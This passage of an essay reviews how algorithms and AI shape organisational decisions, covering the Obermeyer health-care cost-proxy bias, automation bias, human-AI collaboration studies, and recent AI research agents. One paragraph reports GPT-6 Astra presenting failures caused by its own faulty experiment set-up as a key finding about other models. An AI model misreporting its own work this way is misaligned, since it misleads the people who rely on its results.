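average G among cases scoring P = P · var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

When the error in a score varies as much as the goal does, half of any high score is error on average. Cases that score 2 are worth 1 on average, and cases that score 4 are worth 2, so the overestimate grows from 1 to 2. An organisation that searches more widely for high scores will find better cases, but it will also overestimate them by more. Jemielniak thinks algorithms make the problem worse because they optimise for a target so thoroughly.

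The formula treats errors as random across groups, but errors that repeatedly affect the same people do more harm.

### The health-care algorithm

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to pick out the patients who need the most help. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used commercial algorithm, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 44,000 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

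The programme's goal was to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well. Care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Suppose, for simplicity, that each extra illness adds $1,800 to a patient's costs. A Black patient would then need one more illness than a white patient to get the same score. The actual gap at the threshold for automatic selection was close to that, with Black patients averaging 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

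Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three algorithms of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what the algorithm had to predict:

| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
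| --- | --- |
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer then confirmed the bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

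Jemielniak stresses that nothing had malfunctioned. The scores looked precise and well calibrated, and he thinks this kept anyone from noticing the gap between cost and need. Przegalinska reads the same case as an argument for better proxies and regular audits, and sees no reason to stop using algorithms to allocate care.

The 84% drop in bias when the target changed supports Przegalinska. So does the doctors' record, since they made the final decisions about who joined the programme and corrected only a small part of the bias. But the way the problem came to light supports Jemielniak. The algorithm would have done well on any test of how accurately it predicted cost, and it took outside researchers to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. It counts a mild illness the same as a severe one, and the sickest patients aren't always the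 ones who would benefit most from extra nursing.

### Deference and lost context

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems the system didn't flag. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

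Jemielniak argues that organisations reinforce this tendency. Once a score is the routine default, anyone who departs from it spends extra time and faces questions. A claims clerk who wrongly overrules the software has to explain herself, but she may not have to if she wrongly follows it. Jemielniak adds, though, that professionals often criticise or work around algorithms.

His example of lost context comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studied automated welfare systems in the United States. A homeless applicant who clearly qualified for help might have no fixed address to enter, and the system would apply its categories anyway. Przegalinska points out that bureaucratic categories suppress context with or without a computer. That is true, and clerks who had discretion sometimes used it badly. But a sympathetic clerk can make an exception for an applicant, whereas an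 automated form that requires an address excludes everyone without one until somebody changes it. A language model could read the applicant's explanation, which removes part of the problem, but this would help her only if the agency's rules allowed the explanation to count.

### People working with AI advice

For tasks with right answers, researchers have often made the comparison Przegalinska asks for. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. These two experiments show the pattern in accuracy:

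| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. With the hotel reviews, people often rejected correct advice. A human check can therefore make a good system worse. The AI's explanations made no clear difference on average.

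In criminal justice, neither people nor algorithms have done well. Jemielniak cites experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, where giving people algorithmic risk scores didn't straightforwardly improve their decisions. Przegalinska responds with Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's finding that untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used. This is a poor result for COMPAS, but it gives no reason to think people would do better without such a tool.

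Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published up to mid-2023. Two later trials tested doctors with GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than today's. In the first, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The second, in 2025, tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do next for a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

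A question about what to do next often has no single right answer, so experts wrote a marking scheme for the second trial. Under such a scheme, a doctor can earn marks for considering a risk or asking what the patient wants. But the scheme can't establish how much risk a particular patient should accept. A high score therefore shows that the doctor agrees with the experts about good care, though the doctor's decision may differ from what the patient would have chosen.

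Developing business ideas is another task without a right answer. In a 2025 experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals developed product ideas, which experts then rated. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. This counts against Jemielniak, because the AI seems to have broadened how people framed the problem.

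AI advice is more troubling on moral questions. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 people whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. The advice swayed their answers, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

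Someone may eventually find a tumour that a radiologist missed by deferring to bad advice, but no later event reveals that an insurer's directors have adopted the weight their software assigns to a wrong refusal. To detect that, the insurer would have to record what the directors thought before they saw any advice, or have some of them decide without it.

### Managers and data scientists at three banks

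Most of these experiments study one person with one recommendation, but in large organisations other people build the AI before anyone receives its recommendations. In *AI in the Garbage Cans*, Joshi and Chakraborty studied how data scientists and managers worked together at three large banks between 2018 and 2020. The fieldwork included about 600 hours of observation and 67 formal interviews. Their starting point was that theorists expected experts to use AI's recommendations, but researchers who watched experts at work often saw them reject those recommendations, even when they had been keen to try the technology.

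Joshi and Chakraborty found that bank managers and data scientists had different ideas of what a rational decision is. The managers began with a business problem and looked for an efficient solution. The data scientists began with the data, modelled whatever patterns they found, and offered the results as solutions to problems the bank might have. A data science team therefore steadily supplies the kind of ready-made solutions described in the garbage can model.

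The researchers then built a simulation based on that model, in which teams of managers and data scientists supply the energy to solve problems. A number between 0.5 and 1 represents how firmly each member holds to one approach. The team wastes some of its energy when members differ, either within one of the two groups or between them.

The simulation adds little to the fieldwork, because its designers programmed conflict to waste energy. Conflict also made little difference in the five teams they describe. It wasted between 3.7 and 8.5 units, while the teams' useful energy ranged from 735 to 787, and in four of the five teams random waste was larger than waste from conflict. Two of the teams counted the same member twice. The program does not yet include AI, which the researchers plan to add as a search tool or as a participant.

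The observations at the banks raise the question of who chooses the problems. When managers dominate, data scientists may produce analyses to justify decisions they don't believe in, and when data scientists dominate, they may pursue clever solutions to problems nobody has. A bank could train its data scientists to think like managers, but Joshi and Chakraborty point out that it might then lose people who could discover goals the managers had never considered. On this account, building an AI system can prompt an organisation to question its goals, provided the people who build it have some say.

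### Can an AI question the problem it is given?

Jemielniak's most ambitious claim is that AI systems start from a fixed definition of a problem and cannot question it, and that their precise answers discourage people from questioning it too. Przegalinska agrees that narrow systems cannot question their problem definitions but replies that many organisations don't either. The management theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön used the term "single-loop learning" for cases where an organisation corrects its errors without questioning the norms that produced them.

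Organisations can suppress doubt without an algorithm, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights and had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. After NASA officials challenged them, the company's managers withdrew the advice. The launch went ahead, and all seven people aboard died.

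AI agents have changed since the systems Jemielniak mostly describes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

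In an earlier round of the project, a model failed to question its own set-up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that round as 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. The model had misunderstood what it was measuring, even if its calculations were correct.

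Agents with more time have made similar mistakes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. When automated reviews criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers had written the original papers and knew they were reading an AI's work, so they may have favoured their own approach, but bias alone probably doesn't explain two scores that low.

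*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, describes a project in which 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people. The agents routinely corrected their preliminary claims in front of one another, and one publicly retracted its main result. Their studies scored higher than comparable human preprints on rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones.

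So "cannot" is too strong, because agents can propose a different approach and admit that a result was wrong. They are much less reliable at abandoning an approach once they have started. These were all research tasks, and an insurer's claims system has less freedom to choose its questions. If a manager asked a current language model whether cost is a good measure of health need, it would probably mention the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, since their study is famous. But this would help only if somebody asked and somebody with authority over the target acted on the answer.

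### What organisations can do

Reviewing the objective has the clearest measured benefit, as the health-care case showed. The method is simple enough to copy. An organisation lists several plausible targets, trains or scores a version of the system on each, and compares who gains and loses under each one. An insurer could do this by varying the weight on wrong refusals. The method compares only the targets on the list, so it works better if patients and clerks can suggest some.

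Przegalinska cites an argument by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell that formal systems make it easier for people affected by a decision to contest it, because others can examine the systems' logic. Jemielniak thinks that in practice these systems make it harder, since a score looks like a measurement and people don't argue with measurements.

Figures from American health insurance suggest that appeals help, but that few people make them. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the refusals they reconsidered. These figures cover refusals by people as well as software. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 82%, but the figures still show that an insurer that relies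 on appeals to find its mistakes will miss many of them.

An appeal also achieves little if the body that hears it can't question the rule. Moser and colleagues mention the Dutch child-benefit scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly pursued thousands of families. Parents could go to court, but for years judges upheld the authority's harsh reading of the law. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

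Many organisations rely on an employee who can overrule the system. Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide that oversight. Jemielniak borrows the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for employees who have formal authority over a system but not the time or information to use it. They take the blame when something goes wrong, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

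Employees can be effective at overruling software when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody told the staff. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff could form their own view from details of the call and county records.

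Organisations can encourage independent views by having people decide before they see the software's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures with 199 people in 2021. Participants working under these measures followed wrong advice less often than those who just got an explanation with it, but they liked the measures less. A busy claims office would be tempted to drop such a step, because it takes time on every claim and helps only with the ones the software gets wrong.

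Records of overruled decisions can also help an organisation review the software's objective. If an insurer's clerks keep reversing the same kind of refusal, either the clerks are too generous or the software gives too little weight to wrong refusals. More data about those claims may not settle which, so the insurer should send some of the claims to its directors, who set the weight.
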